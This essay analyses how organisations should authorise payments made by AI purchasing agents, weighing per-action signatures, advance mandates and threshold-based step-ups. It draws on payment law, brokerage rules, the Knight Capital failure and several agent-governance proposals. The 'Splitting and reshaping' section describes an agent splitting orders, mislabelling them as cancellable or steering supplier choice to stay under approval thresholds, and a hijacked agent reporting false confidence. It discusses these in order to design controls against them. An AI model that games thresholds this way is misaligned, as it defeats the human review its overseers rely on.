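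Banks may also skip authentication for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries that the payer has approved, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Another exemption covers dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure, and the food company may well use one. The law therefore requires approval of each payment by default but allows exceptions where the Commission judged other safeguards sufficient. It supports signing an unusual payment to a new supplier more strongly than signing all 60.

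Mandates are worst at certification, which US federal courts require from lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every pleading and written motion, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. By presenting the document to the court, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation, among other things. The certification applies to each document separately, so a lawyer cannot sign in January for everything the office will file that year. A judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule.

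Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have filed the results unchecked. Courts repeatedly punished lawyers for this in 2025 and 2026. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a case about a fire that a family blamed on a hoverboard, three lawyers signed a motion that cited nine decisions, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had used his firm's AI tool to add case law. In February 2025, the federal court in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. The other two had not read the motion before it was filed with their signatures, and the court fined them $1,000 each.

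Everyone who signed the motion had to answer for it, so the court did not need to find out why the tool had invented the decisions or whether the lawyer's instructions to it were clear. The two co-signers were responsible even though a colleague had done the drafting. This model is attractive for an organisation that wants a definite person to be responsible for what an agent does.

It gives less reason to think that signing prevents errors. Three people signed, and none of them checked whether the decisions existed. The rule gave each of them a strong reason to check, since a sanction can harm a lawyer's reputation far more than the fine alone would suggest, but the motion still reached the court. Checking is also easier for lawyers than it would be for the finance director. A motion may take many hours to prepare, so looking up nine citations adds little work, whereas she would have to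 examine 60 unrelated payments every day.

### What it costs the finance director

Signing the 60 payments at two minutes each would take her two hours a day, or about 43 hours over the 30-day mandate. If her time costs the company €100 an hour, each signature costs about €3.30 and each day's signing costs €200. On these figures, signing would pay for itself if it prevented one complete loss the size of the tray order every 48 working days.

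That is better value than it first appears, but the arrangement has drawbacks beyond her salary. She spends two hours a day signing instead of doing work that perhaps nobody else can do. Orders the agent prepares overnight have to wait for her, and a supplier's offer may lapse in the meantime. Somebody else has to sign when she is on holiday. The company could share the job among junior staff, within the limits its delegation schedule sets, but they may not know that the company has dropped a product, and her knowledge of such things was a large part of the reason for asking her.

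The time needed for approval also grows with the agent's work. At two minutes each, 600 payments a day would take 20 hours, which no single person could do. This is the strongest support for Wagman's complaint about the checkout button, though she overstates it, because the agent would still find suppliers, compare prices and prepare the orders. Somebody presumably had to approve payments before the company had an agent, so part of the two hours may not be new work.

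The whole case for signing each action assumes that the signer examines what she signs. Two minutes are enough to read an order and compare the bank details with the supplier's record. They are probably not enough to ask the factory whether it still needs the trays, so she has to know that already or be suspicious enough to spend longer. If she spends only ten seconds on each payment, all 60 take ten minutes and the signatures look the same. The company would still know whom to blame for a bad payment, but it would have lost most of its chance to stop one. Research on people who approve long runs of similar requests gives reason to doubt that her attention would last until the sixtieth.

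## The case for signing a mandate in advance

People who favour mandates would rather the finance director didn't spend two hours a day approving payments. She could use part of that time to decide what the agent may buy, then let it make the purchases. This idea underlies the complaint about the faster checkout button. Wagman expects approval to move "from the transaction to the instruction".

One argument for a mandate is that it preserves the speed that makes an agent useful. Under a mandate, the food company's agent can reorder flour as soon as stocks fall, at any hour. The company would lose most of that speed if someone had to sign every order.

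A mandate can also improve the quality of the decisions. Suppose the finance director replaces 43 hours of approvals with eight hours drafting a mandate with the purchasing manager and a lawyer, and ten hours examining 60 of the payments afterwards. She saves 25 hours, and the ten minutes she has for each payment are enough to ring the factory and ask about the trays. Her call comes too late to stop that order, but she can tighten the limits before the agent places the next one.

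Limits also catch things that a person approving one payment at a time can easily miss. Forty sensible orders may together exceed the week's budget, and a duplicate of an invoice paid nine days ago looks much like a new one. A program can track the total spent and the invoices already paid, and it applies the same test to every payment. The board can also read the limits and object to them before the company spends any money. It can't do this with the standards the finance director applies to individual payments, because they are mostly unwritten.

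Finally, organisations already delegate by rule when they give a finance director a spending limit, and any objection to advance consent in itself would apply to that limit too. The better objection is that an agent may not notice a change of circumstances that a finance director would, and can do far more damage in an hour. Mandates therefore need safeguards to make up for these differences, and some older arrangements for consenting in advance suggest what those safeguards should be.

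### Direct debits

A direct debit lets a biller, such as an electricity company, collect money from a customer's bank account. For payments in euros, the customer signs a mandate once. According to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)*, the banking industry's description of its own scheme, that signature both authorises the biller to collect and instructs the customer's bank to pay. The biller then starts each payment, and the customer doesn't have to do anything.

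This gives the payee a good deal of power. The core scheme compensates by allowing the payer some weeks after each debit to claim a refund without giving a reason. *SEPA Direct Debits* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law points out that authorisation matters less when a payer can recover even a payment they authorised. People can sign without much study because a mistake is easy to undo. They can also tell their bank to refuse all direct debits, and a mandate expires 36 months after the last collection.

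Businesses can use a separate scheme without this refund right. According to *SEPA Direct Debit*, a guide from Germany's central bank, the right doesn't apply because the payer's bank has to check the direct debit mandate before it debits the account. The European Payments Council's *Guidance for SEPA Direct Debit Business-to-Business Scheme Mandate Confirmations* (2014) describes the check. Before the first collection, the bank asks the paying company to confirm the details of the mandate it signed. The bank then stores those details and compares every collection with them.

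The business scheme is the better model for the food company. A refund works well for a wrong electricity bill, but a supplier who has delivered the trays the agent ordered has little reason to return the money. The business scheme relies instead on a bank that the biller does not control to run a check before payment.

European law is moving further towards advance consent. Under the final compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) issued in April, a payer who allows a merchant to start later payments must pass strong authentication when setting up the arrangement, but not for each payment. The text also permits repeated bank transfers of varying amounts without fresh authentication, provided the payer has agreed conditions on frequency and amount with the payee and given the bank a matching authenticated instruction. The unconditional refund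 remains limited to direct debits. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, although Parliament's website still listed that step as awaited a few days later (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

Both exceptions depend on the payee asking for the money. The food company's agent works on the payer's side and starts the payments itself, so neither exception clearly covers it. A flour supplier with a standing contract might be able to use the exception for repeated transfers.

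### Discretionary investment accounts

A direct debit leaves little to anyone's judgement, but an investor who gives a broker discretion over an account lets the broker choose what to buy and sell without asking. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, sets the conditions in its rule *3260. Discretionary Accounts*. The customer must first give written authority to a stated individual, and the firm must accept the account in writing. Someone designated by the firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The firm must also review these accounts frequently for trading that is excessive in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account.

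This precedent supports mandates less than it appears to. The customer does not have to approve each trade, but somebody at the firm does. The approval applies to orders already "entered", so it can apparently come after the trade, in which case it is more supervision than permission. The food company could copy this by having a purchasing supervisor review the day's 60 payments every afternoon. The supervisor would catch the trays while the company might still be able to cancel the order, but the reviews would use up much of the time the mandate had saved.

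The formalities also depend on how much discretion the customer gives the broker. If the customer has named the security and the amount, the broker may choose the time and price without written authority. This discretion normally ends with the business day, unless the customer signs and dates an instruction that extends it. On the same principle, an instruction to buy 5,000 trays today at the best available price needs much less paperwork than permission to buy packaging for a month.

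The review for excessive trading addresses a conflict of interest, since a broker who earns commission on every trade has a reason to trade too much. Wagman expects a similar conflict if the companies behind AI agents start to earn fees or advertising money from merchants. Users could not see this conflict, so she proposes a duty of loyalty with disclosure of paid influence, similar to the duties brokers and advisers already have. Limits on amounts would not stop a purchasing agent from steering orders to an approved supplier that pays the agent's vendor a commission.

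### Automatic limits on trading

Stock trading offers the closest parallel, because trading software sends orders far too fast for anyone to approve them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Under the rule, which is in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market:

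- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set beforehand
- orders that exceed limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the system complies with the rule.

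A mandate for an AI agent divides the work between program and signatory in nearly the same way. This is acceptable because an order that exceeds the limits is refused automatically, before it can do any harm. The requirement of exclusive control also applies to agents. The food company should not leave control of its weekly limit to the agent or the agent's vendor, just as a broker may not leave control of a credit limit to the customer.

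### Knight Capital, August 2012

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

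Knight's software split each incoming order into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the original order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

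On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a count that would make it stop. The software turned 212 incoming orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

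Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions first built up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display limits beside them and raised no automatic alerts. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the software kept trading. Earlier that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

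Knight's chief executive had also signed the yearly certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, but still found the certificate defective. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error. In its original assessment, the compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. It had not considered what would happen if the order software itself went wrong.

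Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

A signed limit protects an organisation only if something refuses the actions that exceed it. No program enforced Knight's $2 million limit, so even a flawless certificate, signed by the chief executive in good faith, would not have stopped any trades. The finance director could easily make the same mistake, because AP2 has no standard constraint for her limit of €1.5 million a week. If the limit appears only in the document she signs, and a colleague watches the total on a screen, she will be relying, as Knight did, on a written limit and a person monitoring it, with no program to refuse payments that exceed it.

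The case is just as much a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve every action, since nobody can approve 1,500 trades a second. But the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A human check on one rare and important change would have taken little effort. The food company should therefore require a separate signature for any change to the agent's software or its limits, even if it never requires one for a payment.

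### Drafting the finance director's mandate

Her first version of the mandate covers approved suppliers, amounts and an expiry date. Wagman would find that insufficient, because she wants a mandate to also record what the money is for, the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and the points at which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

Ibrahim and Li (2026), two Huawei researchers, reach a similar view from computer security in *Overlaying Governance*. They treat delegation more like a contract, which sets out who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. Ordinary access tokens fix an application's permissions when the user consents, but their system checks the contract's terms each time the agent makes a request, so permission can depend on the time or the network the agent is using. The agent always acts under its own identity,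 not the user's. If it hands part of a task to another agent, the second agent's powers can only be narrower. Ibrahim and Li prove formally that the system adds these checks soundly to existing access rules, but the proofs cannot show that an organisation has chosen sensible limits.

A fuller mandate for the food company might look like this. The "signing program" is ordinary software that the company controls. It holds the agent key and signs only payments that pass every test.

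| Clause | Wording | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy ingredients and packaging for products on the current production list | The signing program compares each order with the list, which the planning manager keeps up to date |
| Permitted acts | Order from approved suppliers, and pay them at the bank account on file | The signing program checks the supplier and the account number |
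| Limit per action | €10,000 per payment, and one payment per invoice | The signing program, with the credential provider checking the amount again |
| Total limits | €400,000 a day, €1.5 million a week and €5.8 million in all | The signing program keeps the running totals |
| Actions needing approval | Ask the finance director before any order above €5,000 that the company cannot cancel | The signing program waits for her per-action signature |
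| Prohibited acts | Do not split an order to avoid a limit, add a supplier, change bank details or give another agent wider powers | The agent has no access to supplier records, and a buyer looks for split orders every week |
| Expiry | 30 days after signature, with no automatic renewal | Every party that receives the mandate checks the date |
| Revocation | The finance director, her deputy or the treasurer may cancel at any time, and three refused payments within an hour suspend the agent | The signing program stops signing, and the purchasing department tells suppliers |
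| Named owner | The finance director, or her deputy when she is away | The board records both names in its delegation schedule |

The purpose clause is the one that might have stopped the order for trays, but it works only if the planning manager removes the dropped product from the list before the agent places the order. If he is a week late, the agent still buys the trays, and every check succeeds. Even so, the company now has a named person whose job is to keep the list accurate, which it did not have when the mandate mentioned only suppliers and amounts.

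The daily limit slows down a hijacked agent. With only a weekly limit, the agent could spend the full €1.5 million in the time it takes to sign 150 payments of €10,000. The daily limit stops it after 40, and somebody then has until the next morning to notice. Ordinary payments come to about €240,000 a day, so the limit should rarely block them. The overall limit of €5.8 million is roughly a tenth above the month's expected spending and about €600,000 less than the weekly limit alone would allow.

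A revocation clause needs to say more than that the company may cancel. On 1 August 2012 Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they kept trying to repair it while it traded. The clause for the food company therefore names three people who can stop the agent and one event that stops it automatically. An agent that keeps running into its limits may only have a large order to place, but checking this causes only a short delay.

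The company also needs a way to change the mandate. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit B2B Scheme Rulebook 2025 version 1.0* (2024) has separate procedures for issuing, amending and cancelling a direct debit mandate, and for obtaining a copy. The company should review an amendment as carefully as the original, because raising a limit is the easiest way to get around it. Under AP2 the agent drafts the limits that a person signs, so the finance director should compare any new version with the old one line by line.

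The finance director should know which clauses depend on people to enforce them. No program can reliably recognise an order that the agent has split into two plausible halves, so the ban on splitting orders depends on the buyer's weekly review. Commission that suppliers pay to the vendor is even harder to detect, because the payment records wouldn't show it. If the company is worried about this, it will have to address it in its contract with the vendor.

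Before she signs, she can watch her staff test the limits by submitting a payment of €10,001, a second payment for an invoice already settled, a payment to an unapproved supplier and one that would take the day's total over €400,000. The signing program should refuse all four. She can then certify that she watched the system refuse those payments on a given date, which is more exact than certifying that "processes" exist.

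## The case for dividing actions between the two

The finance director's draft mandate already mixes the two arrangements, since the agent must ask her before placing any order above €5,000 that the company cannot cancel. On a third view of signing, all of an agent's actions should be divided this way. The company sorts them into classes and decides for each class whether a person has to sign. A reorder of flour goes through under the mandate, while an order for printed packaging goes back to the finance director as a step-up. The company then has to decide where to draw the lines between classes and how to stop the agent from working around them.

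### When a signature is worth its cost

A signature is worth asking for if it is likely to save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss the company could not recover, d the chance that the signer catches the error, and c the cost of her time and of the delay. On average, the signature saves p × L × d, so the company should ask for one when

p × L × d > c

Suppose one order in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%), the finance director catches 40% of the wrong ones, and each signature costs €5, of which €3.30 is her time and the rest is delay. A signature then saves 0.2% of L on average, which exceeds €5 when L is above €2,500. If she catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to €10,000. The €9,600 order for non-returnable packaging trays is well worth sending to her in the first case but falls just below the threshold in the second. Her clause sets the threshold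 at €5,000, which would be right if she caught 20% of errors.

The company can estimate p × d without knowing p and d separately, because it is the share of orders that she rightly refuses. If she has rightly refused 4 of the last 2,000 similar orders, that share is 0.2% and the threshold is €2,500. The estimate takes a long time to settle, since at 20 signatures a day she would refuse one order every 25 working days. A low refusal rate may mean that the agent makes few mistakes, or that she has stopped looking. Her signature is poor value either way, but if she has stopped looking, the company is also exposed to errors it thinks she is catching. It can test for this by including a few deliberately wrong orders among those she reviews.

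The formula leaves out the good orders she refuses by mistake, and it treats a loss that would bankrupt the company as no worse than many small losses with the same total. A cautious company would ask for signatures on very large actions even where the formula does not require them.

### Why more signatures can catch fewer errors

The catch rate d also depends on how many orders the company sends her. Each extra order leaves less time for the others, and a long run of correct orders leads her to expect the next to be correct too. The table below applies invented catch rates to the company's 60 daily payments. It assumes that one payment in 200 is wrong, that the company can recover nothing from a wrong payment, and that each signature costs €5.

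| Payments she signs, largest first | Their total value | Errors she catches | Average loss prevented per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €85,000 | 40% | €170 | €50 |
| 20 | €138,000 | 25% | €173 | €100 |
| 40 | €202,000 | 15% | €152 | €200 |
| 60 | €240,000 | 10% | €120 | €300 |

On these figures, signing all 60 payments prevents less loss than signing the largest ten, at six times the cost. Going from ten to 20 costs another €50 and prevents only about €3 more in losses. Applied to one payment at a time, the formula would still give 20, because each of the second ten is worth signing when considered by itself. But the formula doesn't account for how each extra signature makes her a little worse at checking all the others. The company should therefore set its threshold somewhat higher than the formula's result.

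This argument depends on how steeply the catch rate falls as she signs more payments. If she still caught 40% of errors when signing all 60, she would prevent €480 of losses a day at a cost of €300, and signing everything would be the better policy. Much of the disagreement with the case for signing every action is therefore about how steeply the rate falls, which a company could measure.

### Reversibility and novelty

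An order's size is a convenient test because a program can read it directly, but the formula depends on the loss the company cannot recover and the chance of error, and neither necessarily rises with the price. The figures here are again illustrative and assume a catch rate of 40%.

| Action | Chance of error | Unrecoverable loss | What a signature saves | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular flour order, €9,000 | 0.5% | €900, since the company can use surplus flour later | €1.80 | Mandate |
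| Packaging trays, €9,600, no returns | 0.5% | €9,600 | €19.20 | Per-action signature |
| First order from a new supplier, €600 | 5% | €600 | €12 | Per-action signature |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | 1% | €50,000 in later payments | €200 | Closed to the agent |

The €9,000 flour order can go through without her, but the €600 order from a new supplier should not. A first order is more likely to be wrong because nobody yet knows whether the supplier's prices, product codes and account number are right. The company also has no record to base an error estimate on, so its 5% figure is little more than a guess.

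Some actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, need a third arrangement, in which the agent takes no part. Her signature on each change would save €200 on average, far more than it costs, but she would still miss 60% of the false changes, leaving an expected loss of €300 per change. If a colleague can ring the supplier on a known number and make the change for €20, the company does better to keep the agent out of it, as her draft mandate already does.

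### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, reach a similar division by asking when an organisation has authorised an agent's output to become an action. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions the agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if the agent understood the task, relied on permitted evidence, used a permitted method and had the authority to act. The agent must ask about an action at the boundary, and must refer anything outside it to a person or do nothing.

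One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is at most 200. It must escalate an international trip, a visa problem or a larger fare increase. The agent also has to use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It is therefore not authorized to buy a cheap ticket chosen under last year's policy, even if everyone would have wanted that ticket.

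An agent or its software often has to estimate whether an action passes these tests. Armesto and Kolb therefore require more confidence for more severe actions. If R(a) is the severity of action a, the agent may act alone only when the probability that all four tests hold is at least α(R(a)), where α never falls as severity rises. They don't specify α further, but it can be derived from the cost formula if a wrong action is defined as one that fails any of the tests. The agent should then act alone only when its confidence is at least 1 − c/(L × d). With c = €5 and d = 40%, the threshold is 95% for a possible loss of €250, 99.5% for €2,500 and 99.95% for €25,000.

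This scheme is weak because its probability estimates are hard to trust. Few companies could tell 99.5% confidence from 99.95%, and a hijacked agent could report near certainty about an intruder's payment. It is safer to use the estimate only to add approvals. An action that the mandate covers can still go to the finance director if confidence is low, but high confidence should never waive a signature that the mandate requires.

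Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops systems they use as illustrations. But they propose useful measures for such experiments, including the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carries out without asking and the share of cases it escalates needlessly. A company needs both measures, because an agent that asks about everything gets a perfect score on the first.

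### Mandato

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, shows how to write the division into the mandate. His system is a proxy, a program between the agent and the company's other software. That software accepts connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot bypass it. *Mandato* is Italian for the civil-law contract under which one person acts for another, and Racioppi models the mandate on that contract so that lawyers and auditors can read it. He acknowledges that courts have not yet confirmed this legal interpretation.

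| Field | What it contains | In the finance director's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique reference | The number that a later cancellation quotes |
| Principal | A person, organisation or role with a verifiable identity | The food company |
| Agent | Its key, its installation and its model version | The purchasing agent |
| Scope | A list of grants, each covering one tool or family of tools | Place orders, pay invoices |
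| Conditions | Time of day, session, where the request comes from, stated purpose | Purchasing for current products |
| Validity | Start and end | 30 days |
| Delegation | Whether the agent may pass on tasks, and through how many levels | One level, for packaging |
| Signature | The principal's digital signature over all the other fields | Hers, on the company's behalf |

Since the agent field includes the model version, a company that switches to a newer model would presumably have to sign a new mandate. This would be a nuisance, but it would make somebody decide whether the old limits suit the new model.

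Each grant names a tool, sets limits on what the agent may ask it to do, and may add a quota, such as a total for all payments. It also assigns one of three classes. "Auto" lets the action go ahead, "confirm" requires a person's approval first, and "forbid" rules it out. When the agent tries to act, the proxy makes one of three decisions:

- permit, if an auto grant covers the action
- escalate, if no auto grant covers it but a confirm grant does
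- deny, in every other case

A grant covers an action only if all the signatures are valid, the mandate is in force, its conditions hold, the action meets every limit in the grant and the quota is not used up. This check does not use a language model. The limits can use only simple tests, such as whether a number is in a range or a supplier is on a list, so that the proxy can output a one-line explanation of each result.

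The finance director has to draft these grants carefully, because under Racioppi's rule an auto grant takes precedence over any other, even a forbid grant. Suppose one grant lets the agent pay any approved supplier up to €10,000, and a second requires confirmation for non-returnable packaging above €5,000. The order for trays meets both, so the proxy permits it without confirmation. To prevent this, she has to exclude such packaging from the first grant or ask for a version of the rule in which the strictest class takes precedence.

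She can use the same rule for large payments. If she adds a confirm grant for payments between €10,000 and €50,000, the €14,000 payment goes to her for approval instead of failing. Another confirm grant, for ordinary payments and with no quota, would cover those that arrive after the agent has used up its daily total. The proxy would then send her each further payment for approval until the next day, which is better than halting all purchases for the rest of the day.

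When the proxy escalates an action, it holds the request and shows her the action beside the clause that requires her approval. The company still has to decide how long to wait for her answer and what to do if none comes. A sensible policy would pass the request to her deputy after an hour and refuse it at the end of the day if neither had answered. If silence counted as approval, actions under a confirm grant would go ahead without review whenever she was too busy to answer, just as they would under an auto grant.

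An agent with permission to delegate can issue a sub-mandate to another agent, but only a narrower one. The purchasing agent could let a packaging agent spend up to €3,000 per order for ten days. It could not raise its own limit, drop a condition, extend the end date or change "confirm" to "auto". Anyone who checks the packaging agent's authority has to verify every signature back to the finance director and confirm that each mandate is narrower than the one it came from.

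Racioppi also provides for later ratification. The principal can approve an action that the proxy has denied or escalated, and the system adds a signed record of the approval without altering the original entry. This is narrower than ratification in law, which applies to an act that has already taken place. If the proxy stopped the €14,000 payment, there is no payment for the company to adopt, and presumably the agent still has to make it.

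Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no empirical results. His targets include recording every action and, for nearly all automatic approvals, adding a delay of no more than 5% of the time a typical action takes. He also plans to measure how long people take to confirm requests and how often they abandon them. He acknowledges that constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*", so an agent could still make mistakes within its mandate even if the system met every target.

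### Thresholds in use

India's central bank requires another identity check for recurring payments above a set amount, even when the customer has authorised them in advance. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a framework issued in April, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid wallet or UPI, the country's instant payment network. Customers must pass an additional identity check when they register the arrangement and for the first payment. After that, only payments above ₹15,000 (about $160) need another check. The limit is ₹100,000 (about $1,050) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

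The framework also requires notice at least 24 hours before each debit. The issuer of the card or account must tell the customer the merchant's name, the amount and the time of the debit, and the customer can opt out of that payment or the whole arrangement. Top-ups for road-toll tags and transit cards are exempt. Notice is a useful compromise between a signature and a mandate, because the customer has to do almost nothing when the payment is right. The food company could have its agent announce non-urgent orders a day ahead and place them unless someone objects. But notice catches errors only if people read it, and it doesn't work for an offer that expires in an hour.

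These rules concern debits that a customer expects, and India has been slower to extend them to AI agents. A planned protocol would let agents make small UPI payments without approval of each one. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the protocol would build partly on a tool that sets money aside for several later debits, which banks currently limit to about $105 for up to 90 days. That caps the agent's total spending as well as each payment. The launch was due in September, but the network's operator postponed it while awaiting central bank clearance, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The open questions included who is accountable when an agent exceeds its authority.

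Utah has applied the idea to medicine. Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah is the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. The plan was for physicians to review the renewals at first and for the program to act alone later. Renewals are a reasonable class to start with because a doctor has already chosen the drug, so p in the formula is low. The value of c is high because doctors' time is scarce; Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, describes a severe shortage of clinicians in the state.

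The state's medical board nevertheless wants the pilot halted. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled it would not intervene. A renewal can also look routine when it isn't. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may need a different dose of a drug they have taken for years, just as the food company no longer needs trays it has ordered many times.

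Starting with full review is sound because it measures the program's error rate before anyone relies on it, but the review has to cover enough cases. If reviewers check n actions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean renewals, the program might still get one in 100 wrong. The food company would need 600 clean payments, or ten working days of review, to support its assumption that at most one in 200 is wrong. The reviewers would have to be very thorough, because an error they miss counts as a clean payment.

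Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026 and updated in May, doesn't set an amount above which a person must approve a transaction. In The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?*, Lee Wan Sie, who heads AI governance at the government agency responsible, gives the example of an organisation that lets an agent approve low-value transactions and sends those above a threshold to a person. She thinks meaningful oversight doesn't require a person to approve every action, but she warns that staff who rely on agents may lose the judgement they need when an exception reaches them. A finance director who sees only the ten hardest orders a day may gradually forget what an ordinary order looks like.

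AP2 also lets an unsure merchant call the user back to sign a confirmation. The supplier of the trays might have noticed that the food company had stopped ordering the matching lids, which no constraint in the mandate would reveal. Under version 0.1 of the AP2 specification, merchants may weigh completed sales against returns and dissatisfied customers when deciding whether to ask. Because asking risks losing the sale, the company should welcome such questions but not rely on them.

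### Splitting and reshaping

The main objection to thresholds is that an agent can arrange its actions to stay below them. For example, it can split a €9,600 order for trays into two orders of €4,800, so that neither reaches the finance director. The agent needn't be hijacked or dishonest to do this. If its task is to get packaging delivered by Friday, and orders above €5,000 tend to wait until Monday, placing two small orders is the quicker way to succeed.

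Cumulative limits are the standard reply. The company could require her signature once non-cancellable orders from one supplier pass €5,000 in a week. The second order for trays would then need her signature, although the first €4,800 would already be spent. Armesto and Kolb state the general principle that permission for each step does not imply permission for the sequence. For example, an organisation may allow the same person to draft payments and approve payments, but not to do both for one payment. Lee likewise warns that many small transactions can add up to a large exposure, and recommends watching volumes and patterns over time.

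Not every scheme includes such limits. One heading in the Reserve Bank of India framework mentions a "velocity check", which limits how much or how often someone pays within a period. However, the text under that heading sets only limits per payment. The framework also exempts these payments from any other limits the customer has set, so customers must rely on the notices and on their right to cancel. Mandato has quotas, but Racioppi lists their interaction with delegation as an open question. If the purchasing agent gives two other agents a quota of €5,000 each, both sub-mandates may be narrower than its own, while together they allow twice the spending the finance director intended.

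Cumulative limits also give her more orders to sign. With an average payment of €4,000, a limit of €5,000 per supplier per week would require her to sign the second order in a week from almost any supplier whose goods the company can't return. If that means signing 40 orders a day, her catch rate falls and the limit defeats its purpose. The company could set a higher limit for suppliers it uses often, or count only orders for the same product.

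Totals don't help when the agent changes the kind of action instead of the amount. It might buy from an expensive established supplier because a cheaper new one would require a signature, or describe an order as cancellable when it isn't. The company can guard against the false description by taking the cancellation terms from the supplier's signed order or its own product list, never from the agent. The choice of supplier is harder to police, because every order is within the mandate and the only sign is a gradual rise in prices.

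Random checks make both tactics less attractive. If the finance director signs the ten riskiest payments each day and also receives a random one in 20 of the others, she has only two or three more to sign, and no order is certain to avoid her. The company should also count how many orders fall just below each threshold. If the agent places 30 orders between €4,500 and €5,000 in a month and only two between €5,000 and €5,500, the company should investigate the reason.

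## The case for assigning losses by rule, whoever signed

A fourth view is that the signature should not decide who pays when an action goes wrong, whether a person signs for each action, signs a mandate in advance, or does some of each. Wagman writes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The finance director's signature on a mandate proves that she let the agent spend up to €10,000 at a time with approved suppliers, but not that the agent chose sensibly or that she could have stopped the order for the wrong packaging trays.

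An agent's provider usually writes the terms, and most users sign them as drafted. OpenAI's terms, for instance, already make users responsible for their agents' transactions. If a signature were enough to shift a loss, a provider could pass every loss to its customers by adding another approval screen. The screen would cost the provider almost nothing, and the agent would make as many mistakes as before.

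People who hold this view can still want signatures as evidence of who authorised what. But they think a separate rule, set in advance by law, a card network or a contract, should decide who bears the loss.

### The cheapest preventer

A common proposal is to place each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in 1970 and called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". The aim is to minimise the combined cost of losses and precautions. The party has little reason to take precautions unless it has to pay for the loss, in which case it will take any that cost less than they save it.

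Suppose the food company's agent would place two orders a year like the one for the trays, losing €9,600 on each, or €19,200 a year. The table uses invented costs and assumes that only the party that bears the loss acts to reduce it.

| Who bears the loss | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food company | The planning manager tells the agent the same day when the company drops a product | €500 | €3,840 | €4,340 |
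| Agent's vendor | The agent asks a buyer before reordering packaging made for one product | €2,000 | €7,680 | €9,680 |
| Supplier | A clerk rings the company before making custom trays | €3,000 | €13,440 | €16,440 |
| Credential provider | None, since it sees the amount and the payee but not the goods | €0 | €19,200 | €19,200 |

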